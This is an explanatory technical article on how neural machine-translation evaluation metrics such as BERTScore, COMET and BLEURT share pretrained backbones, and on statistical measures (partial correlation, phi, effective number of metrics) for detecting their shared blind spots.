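# Shared pretrained models as a source of common blind spots in neural evaluation metrics

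## Neural evaluation metrics and the pretrained models inside them

A neural evaluation metric scores machine-written text with a neural network, usually by comparing the text with its source, a human-written reference, or both. Researchers use such metrics to rank translation systems, summarisers and image captioners because human ratings are slow and expensive. Developers rarely train a metric from scratch. They start from a backbone, a large network already trained on general text, such as BERT or XLM-RoBERTa, and compute a quality score from its internal vectors or word probabilities. Many popular metrics have the same backbone or closely related ones, so a weakness in one network could appear in several metrics at once. Agreement between those metrics would then be poor evidence of the text's quality.

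Older metrics contain no pretrained model. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, is a lexical metric. It counts the runs of words, typically one to four words long, that a candidate translation shares with the reference, and it penalizes candidates that are too short. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduces a neural metric of the same name and compares it with BLEU. The paper ranks 560 German-to-English translations by closeness to the reference, using human judgement, BLEU and BERTScore separately. One reference reads "According to opinion in Hungary, Serbia is 'a safe third country'", and the machine translation reads "According to Hungarian view, Serbia is a 'safe third country'". Human raters ranked this pair 23rd. BLEU ranked it 465th because, although eight of the ten words match, no run of four tokens does when punctuation marks are counted as tokens.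 BERTScore, which can match "view" with "opinion", ranked it 96th.

The same tolerance can also lead a metric to overrate a wrong translation. In another example, the reference says that poor knowledge of German is an obstacle to finding work, but the machine translation says English. Human raters ranked that translation 558th of 560, while BLEU ranked it 313th and BERTScore 131st. A blind spot is a kind of error that a metric fails to penalise, and researchers have since found that COMET, the most widely used neural metric in translation, is lenient towards wrong numbers and names.

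### Three ways to get a score out of a pretrained model

BERT and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) are encoders, networks that turn text into vectors, or lists of numbers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. Each token is converted to a vector, which a stack of layers then revises based on the tokens around it. To train the network, developers hide some of the tokens in a large body of text and adjust the network to predict them from their surroundings. This training does not concern translation quality, but it produces similar vectors for words that play similar roles in similar contexts. In a multilingual encoder such as XLM-R, this roughly holds across languages too.

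BERTScore works directly on those vectors. The program runs a reference of $m$ tokens and a candidate of $n$ tokens through the encoder. It then computes $c_{ij}$, the cosine similarity between the vector of the reference's $i$-th token and that of the candidate's $j$-th, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Every token then pairs with the most similar token in the other sentence:

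$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}c_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}c_{ij},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall $R$ drops when something in the reference has no good match in the candidate, precision $P$ drops when the candidate contains something extra, and $F$ combines them. Rare words can optionally be given more weight. People usually describe BERTScore as unsupervised, which is nearly true because no human rating enters the formula. However, Zhang and colleagues used human ratings to choose the encoder layer. The last layers work badly for this purpose, so they picked the layer that correlated best with ratings from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In RoBERTa-large, an English model, this was the 17th of 24 layers.

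Regression metrics learn mainly from human ratings. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) further trained the pretrained BERT on millions of synthetic examples, then fitted it to human scores. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic model. The encoder $\mathbf{F}$ reads reference $x$ and candidate $\tilde{x}$ together and returns one vector $\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{F}(x,\tilde{x})$, from which a linear layer predicts the rating, $\hat{y}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{b}$.

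*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), from the translation company Unbabel, also takes the source sentence as input. It encodes source, candidate and reference separately and averages each into a sentence vector, $s$, $h$ and $r$. It concatenates $h$ and $r$ with the elementwise products $h\odot s$ and $h\odot r$ and the absolute differences $|h-s|$ and $|h-r|$. A small network turns the result into a score, and training minimises the squared difference between that score and the human one. The encoder is frozen for the first pass through the data, then trained at a third of the learning rate that the small network had in that pass. This is meant to preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining, and presumably it preserves the encoder's faults too.

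Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *UniTE*, kept the squared error and the XLM-R encoder but joined the sentences into one sequence, so that candidate and reference interact inside every layer. One trained model accepts the candidate with the source, the reference or both. *The Inside Story* (2023), which traces the scores of COMET and UniTE back to individual words, also notes that the two metrics share a backbone but use it differently, since COMET encodes the sentences separately and UniTE encodes them together.

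The remaining design treats evaluation as generation. Yuan and Neubig (2021), in *BARTScore*, took BART, a pretrained model that reads one text and writes another, and asked how probable the candidate would be as its output. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, a 2022 paper that builds on BARTScore, writes the score as the average log probability per token,

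$$\text{BARTScore}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},r)$$

where $y$ is the candidate of $N$ tokens, $r$ the reference and $\theta$ the model's weights. With the source in place of $r$, the same sum measures faithfulness to the source. The design needs no ratings, but it has an obvious hazard, since text can be probable because it is good or merely because it is easy to predict.

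More recent metrics often skip all three constructions and simply prompt a large language model for a score.

### Which model is inside which metric

Papers often describe a metric as "based on BERT", but the phrase can refer to different pretrained models. The documentation for BERTScore's software, *bert-score*, lists RoBERTa-large as the default for English, a Chinese BERT for Chinese and multilingual BERT for most other languages. BLEURT's backbone has changed between versions. The first releases used English BERT. BLEURT-Extended followed, and Pu and colleagues trace it to multilingual BERT. Google Research, which maintains the software, has recommended BLEURT-20 since October 2021. *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the list of released versions, identifies BLEURT-20's backbone as RemBERT, a 32-layer model for 104 languages.

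*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that metrics built on the same pretrained model move together when a translation system is trained on one of them. It gives two such pairs. The first is BERTScore and BLEURT, described as "both based on BERT". But the study used BLEURT-20, which is built on RemBERT, while BERTScore uses RoBERTa-large by default for translations into English. These two models have different tokenisers and share no weights. The second pair, COMET and UniTE, does share a pretrained model.

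In the table below, "base" versions have 12 layers and "large" versions have 24. A direct assessment is a rating from 0 to 100 for a whole translation. In MQM, raters mark individual errors.

| Metric | Backbone | Size | Training data for the metric | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, English | RoBERTa | large | no ratings, except to choose a layer | candidate, reference |
| BERTScore, Chinese | Chinese BERT | base | no ratings, except to choose a layer | candidate, reference |
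| BERTScore, most other languages | multilingual BERT | base | no ratings, except to choose a layer | candidate, reference |
| BARTScore | BART | large | no ratings | candidate with reference or source |
| BLEURT, early releases | English BERT | 2 to 24 layers | synthetic pairs, then WMT ratings 2015–2018 | candidate, reference |
| BLEURT-20 | RemBERT | 579 million parameters | about 430,000 WMT ratings 2015–2019, about 160,000 synthetic pairs | candidate, reference |
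| COMET, 2020 paper | XLM-R | base | post-editing effort, WMT rankings or in-house MQM, one per version | source, candidate, reference |
| COMET-22 | XLM-R | large, 550 million parameters | WMT direct assessments 2017–2019 and a quality-estimation corpus | source, candidate, reference |
| CometKiwi-22 | InfoXLM | large | as COMET-22 | source, candidate |
| UniTE | XLM-R | large | synthetic pairs, then WMT ratings | candidate with source, reference or both |
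| xCOMET | XLM-R XL or XXL | 3.5 or 10.7 billion parameters | WMT direct assessments and MQM | source, candidate, optional reference |
| MetricX-24 | mT5 | up to 13 billion parameters | direct assessments, then a mixture with MQM | candidate with source, reference or both |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3 | 12 billion parameters | direct assessments and MQM, WMT 2015–2023 | source, candidate; reference in one variant |

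A single row of this table can cover more than one pretrained model. For the 2022 WMT competition, UniTE's developers tried replacing XLM-R with InfoXLM, a related model. *Alibaba-Translate China's Submission for WMT 2022 Metrics Shared Task* (2022) reports better agreement with human raters on English–German, worse agreement on English–Russian and Chinese–English, and no consistent gain overall. The team then used mainly InfoXLM models for English–German and XLM-R models for the other two pairs, all under one metric name.

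*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) lists the backbones of all 48 metrics in the 2025 competition, as far as the entrants disclosed them. Twelve metrics contain XLM-R, including BERTScore, which the organisers ran on XLM-R instead of its usual default models. Seven contain Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. Most of the other backbones are language models from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and similar families. BLEU and two other lexical metrics have no backbone.

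A count of backbones still understates the overlap, because some metrics reuse another metric's trained model and so aren't independent of it. RankedCOMET, a 2025 entry, converts the released COMET-22 model's scores to ranks within each language pair, which doesn't change the order of the translations. RoBERTa-LS, another 2025 entry, continues training COMET-22 on longer passages. SEGALE-QE splits long documents into aligned sentences and scores them with MetricX.

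### What two metrics can have in common

Metrics with the same backbone share a tokeniser, pretraining text and initial weights. If the tokeniser breaks an unusual surname into the same fragments in two metrics, both start from the same poor representation of it. The pretraining text determines which languages and subjects the encoder represents well. The initial weights determine which sentences have similar representations before any training on ratings, and a modest amount of further training may never separate two that started out almost identical. These are reasons to expect shared blind spots, but they do not show how large the effect is, and several other things that metrics share could produce the same pattern.

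The most important of these is the rating data. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen et al., 2024) describes WMT's direct assessments as still the most abundant source of training data for neural metrics. BLEURT-20, COMET-22 and MetricX-25 have different backbones, but all three trained on ratings from 2017 to 2019. Google Research notes that WMT's annotators had to judge whether a translation conveyed the meaning of the reference, but that in practice their ratings closely tracked fluency. A metric trained on those ratings may well score a fluent mistranslation too highly, whatever encoder it uses.

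Zouhar and colleagues also showed that changing the training ratings can shift a metric's scores even when its architecture stays the same. When they retrained COMET without the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings, its average score for the same set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. Removing the highest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings lowered the English–Chinese average from 0.770 to 0.751.

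The training objective can also contribute to blind spots. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating of all the translations that the model represents with similar vectors. If a wrong digit barely changes a translation's vector, and most translations with similar vectors were good, the trained metric will give the bad translation a good score too. This can happen with any regression metric. The backbone determines which errors barely change the vector, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the training objective here, even in principle.

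Metrics can also share code and working practices. Wan and colleagues built UniTE on COMET's published software and followed COMET in choosing XLM-R and in collecting and preparing data. UniTE and COMET, the best-matched pair in Yan and colleagues' study, therefore have a good deal in common besides their backbone.

Finally, some inputs are hard for metrics of all kinds. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, one reference describes a man of "about 5ft 11in" and the translation gives his height as 1.80 metres. Human raters ranked the pair 124th of 560, while BERTScore ranked it 551st and BLEU 528th. BLEU has no pretrained model, training ratings or training objective, so none of these can explain its failure. Long texts can also cause shared failures. BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R all have input limits of about 512 tokens, and BERTScore's software cuts off any text beyond that, as BLEURT's does at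 its own limit. Two metrics with different encoders can therefore both miss an error in the last paragraph of a long text.

An experiment on the backbone would have to replace only the pretrained model and hold all of this fixed. The InfoXLM trial came fairly close, but its published results compare how well the versions of the metric agree with human raters. Two versions can agree with raters equally well whether or not they make errors on the same sentences, so this comparison doesn't show whether their errors overlap.

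### Optimising for a metric, and checking with people

Blind spots matter most when someone optimises a system for the metric's score, because the system can then produce inputs to the metric that no ordinary test set contains. The translation literature has three main ways of optimising for a score.

Minimum risk training (MRT) fine-tunes a translation system so that its outputs score higher on a chosen metric. For each source $x$ with reference $y$, the system proposes candidates $\hat{y}$ (Yan and colleagues used twelve), and training lowers the expected loss

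$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\hat{y}}P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

where $\Delta$ is large when the metric's score is low. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding leaves the system alone. It samples many translations of a sentence and keeps the one that scores best on average when the others serve as references. Quality estimation (QE) means scoring a translation from the source alone, without a reference, as CometKiwi does, and QE reranking keeps whichever candidate such a metric scores highest. MRT incurs its cost once, in training, while MBR decoding and QE reranking incur theirs with every sentence.

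The result is usually checked against Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which human raters mark each error in a translation with its type and severity. WMT's scheme generally adds one penalty point for a minor error and five for a major one, so lower totals are better. Conventions vary, though. Rei and colleagues trained one of their COMET models on an in-house version that also gave critical errors ten points and subtracted the penalty from 100, so higher scores were better.

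### Why translation supplies most of the evidence

Testing whether two metrics fail together requires many outputs that both metrics and people have scored. WMT produces these every year. The 2025 round covered 16 language pairs with output from around 20 systems in each, most of it with two independent human judgements, and the organisers released the data and the tool for analysing it. Other kinds of text have had nothing on this scale. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore against human judgements of 149 translation systems from a single year of WMT and of twelve entries in an image captioning contest. Translation researchers also publish the weights of many of their metrics, so others can train a system against one metric and see how its scores on the rest change.

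The drawback of this abundance is that the ratings that make translation easy to study are largely the ones its metrics were trained on. Metrics also share data partly by design. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) announced training and validation data for each of its three main subtasks, open to every entrant, with one set of human ratings as the standard for all. So translation metrics that share a backbone nearly always share data too. There is less work on image metrics and reward models, but some of it varies the backbone while keeping the data the same.

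## How shared error between metrics is measured

Two metrics' scores can correlate because both track translation quality and because both make the same mistakes. A simple model shows how to separate these two sources of agreement.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Let $M_i$ be the score that metric $i$ gives a translation, and suppose that

$$M_i=Q+S+E_i$$

where $Q$ is the translation's true quality, $S$ is the error that the metrics share and $E_i$ is the metric's own error. Suppose also that these parts are uncorrelated with one another and that every metric has the same variances. Then

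$$\operatorname{corr}(M_1,M_2)=\frac{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad \operatorname{corr}(M_i,Q)=\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2}},\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two metrics' errors.

In an example with two metrics, quality has variance 1, the error they share has variance 0.5 and each metric's own error has variance 0.25, so each score has variance 1.75. The metrics correlate at 1.5/1.75 = 0.86 with each other and at 1/√1.75 = 0.76 with quality, and their errors correlate at 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. If the total error variance stayed at 0.75 but all of the error were independent, each metric would still correlate with quality at 0.76, but the correlation between the metrics would fall to 1/1.75 = 0.57. Researchers usually rank metrics by their correlation with human ratings, and that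 ranking would be the same in both cases.

The figure of 0.57 is 0.76 squared, because in this model metrics with independent errors correlate at the product of their correlations with quality. Any excess comes from shared error. A correlation between metrics is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate each one is. COMET and BLEURT have correlated at 0.75 in competition data. That would require no shared error if each correlated with quality at 0.87, but it would imply an error correlation of about 0.42 if each correlated with quality at 0.76.

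The correlation between scores also depends on how much the translations differ in quality. In the table, the total error variance stays at 0.75 and only the variance of quality changes.

| Variance of quality | Metric with quality | Metric with metric, errors correlated at 0.67 | Metric with metric, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

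Shared error is easiest to detect among translations of similar quality, which are also the ones that developers of strong systems need to tell apart. When some translations are excellent and others terrible, any two competent metrics agree, and shared error is almost impossible to detect.

The model does not explain where $S$ comes from. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) addresses the corresponding question about human experts. In its model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available cues plus random noise. Opinions correlate more strongly when the cues are themselves correlated and when experts weight them similarly, and the correlation between cues plays a central role. Metrics loosely fit this description. The backbone supplies the cues, and the rating data and training objective determine the weights. Noise lowers the correlation, so a metric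 can look independent of the others just because it is unreliable.

### Correlations between scores

The most common measures use only the metrics' scores, without human ratings, so they cannot separate $Q$ from $S$. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of translations that the two metrics put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Values of different coefficients cannot be compared directly. If the scores in the example follow a normal distribution, the Pearson correlation is 0.86, the Spearman correlation is 0.85 and Kendall's tau is 0.66.

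Tied scores are another problem for Kendall's tau. *The Devil is in the Errors*, a 2023 paper on using large language models to mark individual translation errors, notes that the variants of tau treat ties inconsistently and can be biased against metrics that produce many of them. It therefore also reports a pairwise accuracy that credits correctly predicted ties. The choice of variant matters for metrics that count errors, because they tie any two translations in which they find none.

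Researchers compute these coefficients either over segments, which are usually single sentences, or over systems, after averaging each system's scores. The results can differ greatly. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, found that metrics correlated much less with human ratings over segments than over systems. Averaging explains at least part of this gap. If a metric's own error varies at random from one segment to the next, averaging over 1,000 segments divides its variance by 1,000. Error shared between metrics shrinks just as fast if it is equally random. Averaging does not remove error that affects one system more than another, such as a tendency to overrate a system with a particularly fluent style. A correlation over systems can therefore miss many blind spots that matter for individual sentences.

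The correlation is also computed over few systems, so one very bad system can dominate the result. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses WMT results in which leading metrics correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 over a large group of systems, but some of the correlations were negative among the four best systems. A bad outlier inflates the correlation between two metrics in the same way, because it adds variance in quality.

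The source text alone can produce a correlation across segments. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) tests measures of metric quality with "sentinel" metrics, trained on WMT ratings with part of the input deliberately withheld. One receives only the source and another only the reference, so each gives the same score to every translation of a segment. Such a metric can correlate with human ratings across segments only because some segments tend to receive better translations than others. Two ordinary metrics can correlate with each other for the same reason.

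For two systems $a$ and $b$ translating the same source, any part of metric $M_i$'s score that depends only on the source cancels in the difference $M_i(a)-M_i(b)$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) correlates these differences with the corresponding differences in human scores, separately for each pair of systems. The same calculation between two metrics shows whether they score the same translations higher, but not whether those translations are better.

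### Correlations between changes during optimisation

When a developer trains a system to score well on one metric, other metrics can be tracked at successive checkpoints, the saved versions of the system. Yan and colleagues' finding that some metrics move together is an observation of this type. Between two checkpoints the change in a metric's average score is

$$\Delta M_i=\Delta Q+\Delta S+\Delta E_i$$

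Training that exploits only the first metric's own error raises $M_1$ and leaves $M_2$ unchanged. Both scores rise if training exploits shared error or if the translations really improve. Two scores that rise steadily will have a correlation near 1 across checkpoints, whatever the reason for the rise. Correlating the step-by-step changes removes a constant trend, but it cannot distinguish a change in quality ($\Delta Q$) from a change in shared error ($\Delta S$). To tell them apart, people have to rate the system's output before and after training. If both metrics rise while the human ratings stay level or fall, the metrics probably share an error that the training has exploited.

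This measure can reveal errors that a calculation on an ordinary test set would miss. A shared error that is rare in normal output contributes almost nothing to $\sigma_S^2$, and therefore to $r$, until training makes it common. But there are usually few checkpoints, and each resembles the one before it, so a dozen checkpoints provide much less information than a dozen separate systems would.

### Correlations between errors

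With a human score for each translation, one can remove quality from the comparison. The partial correlation between two metrics given quality is the correlation that remains after fitting each metric's scores to quality with a straight line and keeping only the residuals, the parts that the line does not explain:

$$r_{12\cdot Q}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1Q}r_{2Q}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1Q}^2)(1-r_{2Q}^2)}}$$

In the example, the partial correlation is (0.857 − 0.571)/(1 − 0.571) = 0.67, which equals the error correlation. With independent errors it is zero. Translation metrics have no common scale, but the formula works even if one metric runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 25. It assumes a straight-line relationship. If two metrics level off for good translations, their scores will depart from the line in the same places, and the partial correlation will count this as shared error.

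When a model and a human rate on the same scale, subtracting the human's rating from the model's gives a measure of the model's error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the pairs by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these residuals between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Kim and colleagues caution that such ratings are subjective, which matters because any mistake in the human rating enters both models' residuals.

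### Counting joint failures

Some tests record only success or failure. A metric either scores a correct translation above a damaged one or it does not. If metric $i$ fails on a fraction $p_i$ of the cases and both metrics fail on a fraction $p_{12}$, the phi coefficient is

$$\phi=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of two lists of zeros and ones, which here record whether each metric fails on each case. Suppose two metrics each fail on 100 of 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on about 10 cases. If they fail together on 70, phi is (0.07 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.67.

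Phi requires a known right answer for each case and ignores how large each error is. It also can't reach 1 when the metrics have different failure rates. If one metric fails on 10% of the cases and another fails on all of those plus a further 20%, phi is only 0.51, even though the second metric shares every failure of the first. Phi also isn't comparable with a correlation of continuous errors. If two metrics' errors are normally distributed and correlate at 0.67, and a failure is any score inflated by more than that metric's median error, phi is 0.46.

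Related measures start from agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Error consistency is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, $(c_{obs}-c_{exp})/(1-c_{exp})$. When the two models have the same failure rate, it equals phi.

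Goel and colleagues point out that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), addresses both points for multiple-choice questions. It keeps the same fraction but redefines its terms:

$$c_{obs}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o),\qquad c_{exp}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

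Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the two models assign to option $o$, and $\bar p_i$ is the average probability model $i$ assigns to the correct option. The set of questions is $D$, and question $x$ has $|O(x)|$ options. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and positive values mean they agree more often.

CAPA is hard to apply to translation metrics because most of them return one number instead of probabilities over options. One could treat each metric's highest-scoring translation as its choice and give it probability 1, but with only two candidates CAPA then reduces to error consistency. CAPA can also miss shared errors because it uses probabilities. For example, two identical copies of a model that always splits its probability evenly between two options get a CAPA of 0, although they share every error.

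For multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure, counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The average on one leaderboard was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. This measure is useless when metrics choose between two translations, because two metrics that are both wrong must have chosen the same one.

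### The effective number of metrics

An error correlation becomes easier to interpret when one converts it into a number of independent metrics. Let $k$ metrics each have error variance $v$, and let $r$ be the mean correlation between their errors. The average of their scores has error variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[kv+k(k-1)rv\right]=\frac{v}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right]$$

while the average of $n$ independent metrics has error variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of metrics:

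$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The idea comes from research on expert advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent sources, often very few.

Five metrics whose errors correlate at $r$ = 0.67 are equivalent to 5/3.67, or about 1.4, metrics with independent errors. In the worked example, averaging five metrics cuts the variance of their individual errors from 0.25 to 0.05 but leaves the shared error variance at 0.5, so the total falls only from 0.75 to 0.55. The average correlates with quality at 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a single metric and 0.93 for the average of five metrics with independent errors. Adding more metrics hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.5 here.

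To count independent errors, this formula needs the correlation between the metrics' errors, which is easily confused with the correlation between their scores. Broomell and Budescu use the correlation between experts' opinions, and show that the formula then matches a 1978 formula by Hogarth for the accuracy of a group's average. But that correlation includes the experts' agreement about the truth. For five metrics with entirely independent errors, the score correlation of 0.57 would give an effective number of 1.5 instead of 5. That figure correctly describes how much averaging improves the squared correlation with quality, but it is far too low as a count of independent errors, because accurate metrics have correlated scores even when their errors are independent.

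A higher effective number does not always mean a better set of metrics, because adding independent noise to each metric also makes their errors less correlated. If the variance of each metric's own error in the example rises from 0.25 to 1, $r$ falls to 0.33 and the effective number of five metrics rises from 1.4 to 2.1, but the error variance of their average also rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

The mean correlation can also hide a cluster of metrics with similar errors. Suppose the errors of three of five metrics correlate at 0.9 with one another, while the errors of the other two are independent of all the rest. The mean over all ten pairs is 0.27, which gives an effective number of 2.4. That is correct for a plain average, but a weighted average that counted the cluster as roughly one metric would be worth 3.1 independent ones. The full table of pairwise correlations is therefore worth checking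 along with the mean.

### Inputs that are hard for every metric

Errors can be correlated without a common component such as a backbone. The classic demonstration comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, some designers of critical systems proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when such programs would fail independently.

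Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. If two versions come from programmers chosen at random, the probability that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

$$E[\theta^2]=\left(E[\theta]\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

Independence requires the joint probability to equal $(E[\theta])^2$, so it holds only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 instead of 0.25. The coins do not influence each other, but the probability is higher because both are tossed under the same condition.

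Even rare, mild variation in input difficulty can have a large effect on a system's reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' versions to fail. A single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, five would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but with this variation in difficulty, the system needs seventeen.

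In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss it with one another. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, whereas their individual failure rates would imply fewer than 130 joint failures if failures were independent. Four programmers made the same conceptual mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is untrue at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, but they also mention typical human misconceptions, and a count of joint failures cannot distinguish between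 these explanations.

The result implies that two metrics with different backbones, training data and objectives will have correlated failures if both fail more often on long sentences. If they have the same failure probability $\theta$ on each segment and otherwise fail independently, phi equals $\operatorname{Var}(\theta)/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the average failure rate. Suppose two such metrics each fail on 5% of 800 easy segments and 40% of 200 hard ones. Each fails on 120 of the 1,000 segments. They fail together on about 34, compared with the 14 expected if difficulty is ignored, which gives a phi of 0.19.

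Stratifying means computing phi separately for the easy and hard segments. In this example, it is zero in both groups. If the metrics had failed together on 60 of the hard segments, instead of the 32 expected by chance, phi in that group would have been 0.58, and difficulty alone would not have explained the shared failures. A permutation test can check this for many metrics at once. The analyst shuffles each metric's failures among segments of similar difficulty, which preserves its failure rate at each difficulty level but breaks any other link between metrics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this test and the effective-number formula to a panel of nine language models and found a mean phi of 0.39, compared with 0.06 after shuffling.

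Stratifying by difficulty works only as well as the measure of difficulty. One option is to predict difficulty from the source text. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that its best learned predictor of this type, Sentinel-src-24, reached a correlation of 0.25 with difficulty measured by human ratings of translations, while an oracle limited to the source text reached 0.40. Strata based on such predictions would still contain a wide mix of easy and hard segments. Translation difficulty can also differ from evaluation difficulty. For example, one system can copy an unusual surname correctly, while a metric fails to notice when another system gets it wrong.

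Researchers can instead infer difficulty from the failures themselves, but this can remove the shared error they are trying to measure. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues. They fitted a model in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. Allowing questions to differ in difficulty greatly reduced the apparent correlation between language models, and turned some strongly positive correlations slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had judged that difficulty was not a significant confounder, but they relied on a preliminary check of whether models were more similar on harder questions, which is a less demanding test than estimating the difficulty of each question.

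Jo and colleagues then showed that this adjustment can go too far. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost disappeared, because a question that all of those models got wrong counted as difficult. The correlations returned as they added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 closely related statistical models that predicted people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint failures.

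Researchers studying translation metrics should therefore not estimate difficulty from XLM-R metrics alone. If these metrics all fail on a surname that XLM-R represents badly, the analysis will treat that segment as hard and hide the shared blind spot. A more diverse set of metrics reduces this problem and also provides a baseline. Suppose the shared error of 0.5 in the worked example consists of 0.3 from the backbone and 0.2 from difficulty that affects all metrics. Errors will then correlate at 0.67 for two metrics with the same backbone and at 0.27 for two with different backbones. Difficulty common to all metrics can't explain the gap between these correlations, although shared training data still might.

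### Noise in human ratings

All the error measures so far treat the human rating as the truth, but a rating is $H=Q+N$, where $N$ is the rater's error. Subtracting the rating from two metrics gives $S+E_1-N$ and $S+E_2-N$, so $N$ appears in both residuals and looks like an error that the metrics share. The table shows the effect in the worked example when $N$ has variance 0.5.

| Measure | Metrics with shared error | Metrics with independent errors |
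|---|---|---|
| Correlation of true errors | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correlation of residuals after subtracting one rating | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Partial correlation given one rating | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Partial correlation given the average of two ratings | 0.74 | 0.21 |

Two metrics that share only their accuracy can thus appear to have errors correlated at 0.3 or 0.4. The correlation of 0.65 that Kim and colleagues found for résumés must include some of this effect. Noise alone is less likely to explain it, because the variance of the noise would have to be nearly twice that of each model's own error.

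Averaging several ratings reduces the problem, but a better solution with two independent ratings is to subtract the first rater's score from the first metric and the second rater's score from the second metric. The two residuals then no longer contain the same rater error, so their covariance is just $\sigma_S^2$, or 0.5 in the example. Converting this into a correlation requires the metrics' error variance without the rater noise. The variance of each residual is 1.25, and the noise variance is the variance of one rater's scores minus the covariance between the two raters, here 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The correlation is therefore 0.5/(1.25 − 0.5) = 0.67, which is the true value. The calculation requires metrics and ratings on a common scale. The 2025 WMT data, with two human judgements for most outputs, come close to meeting its requirements.

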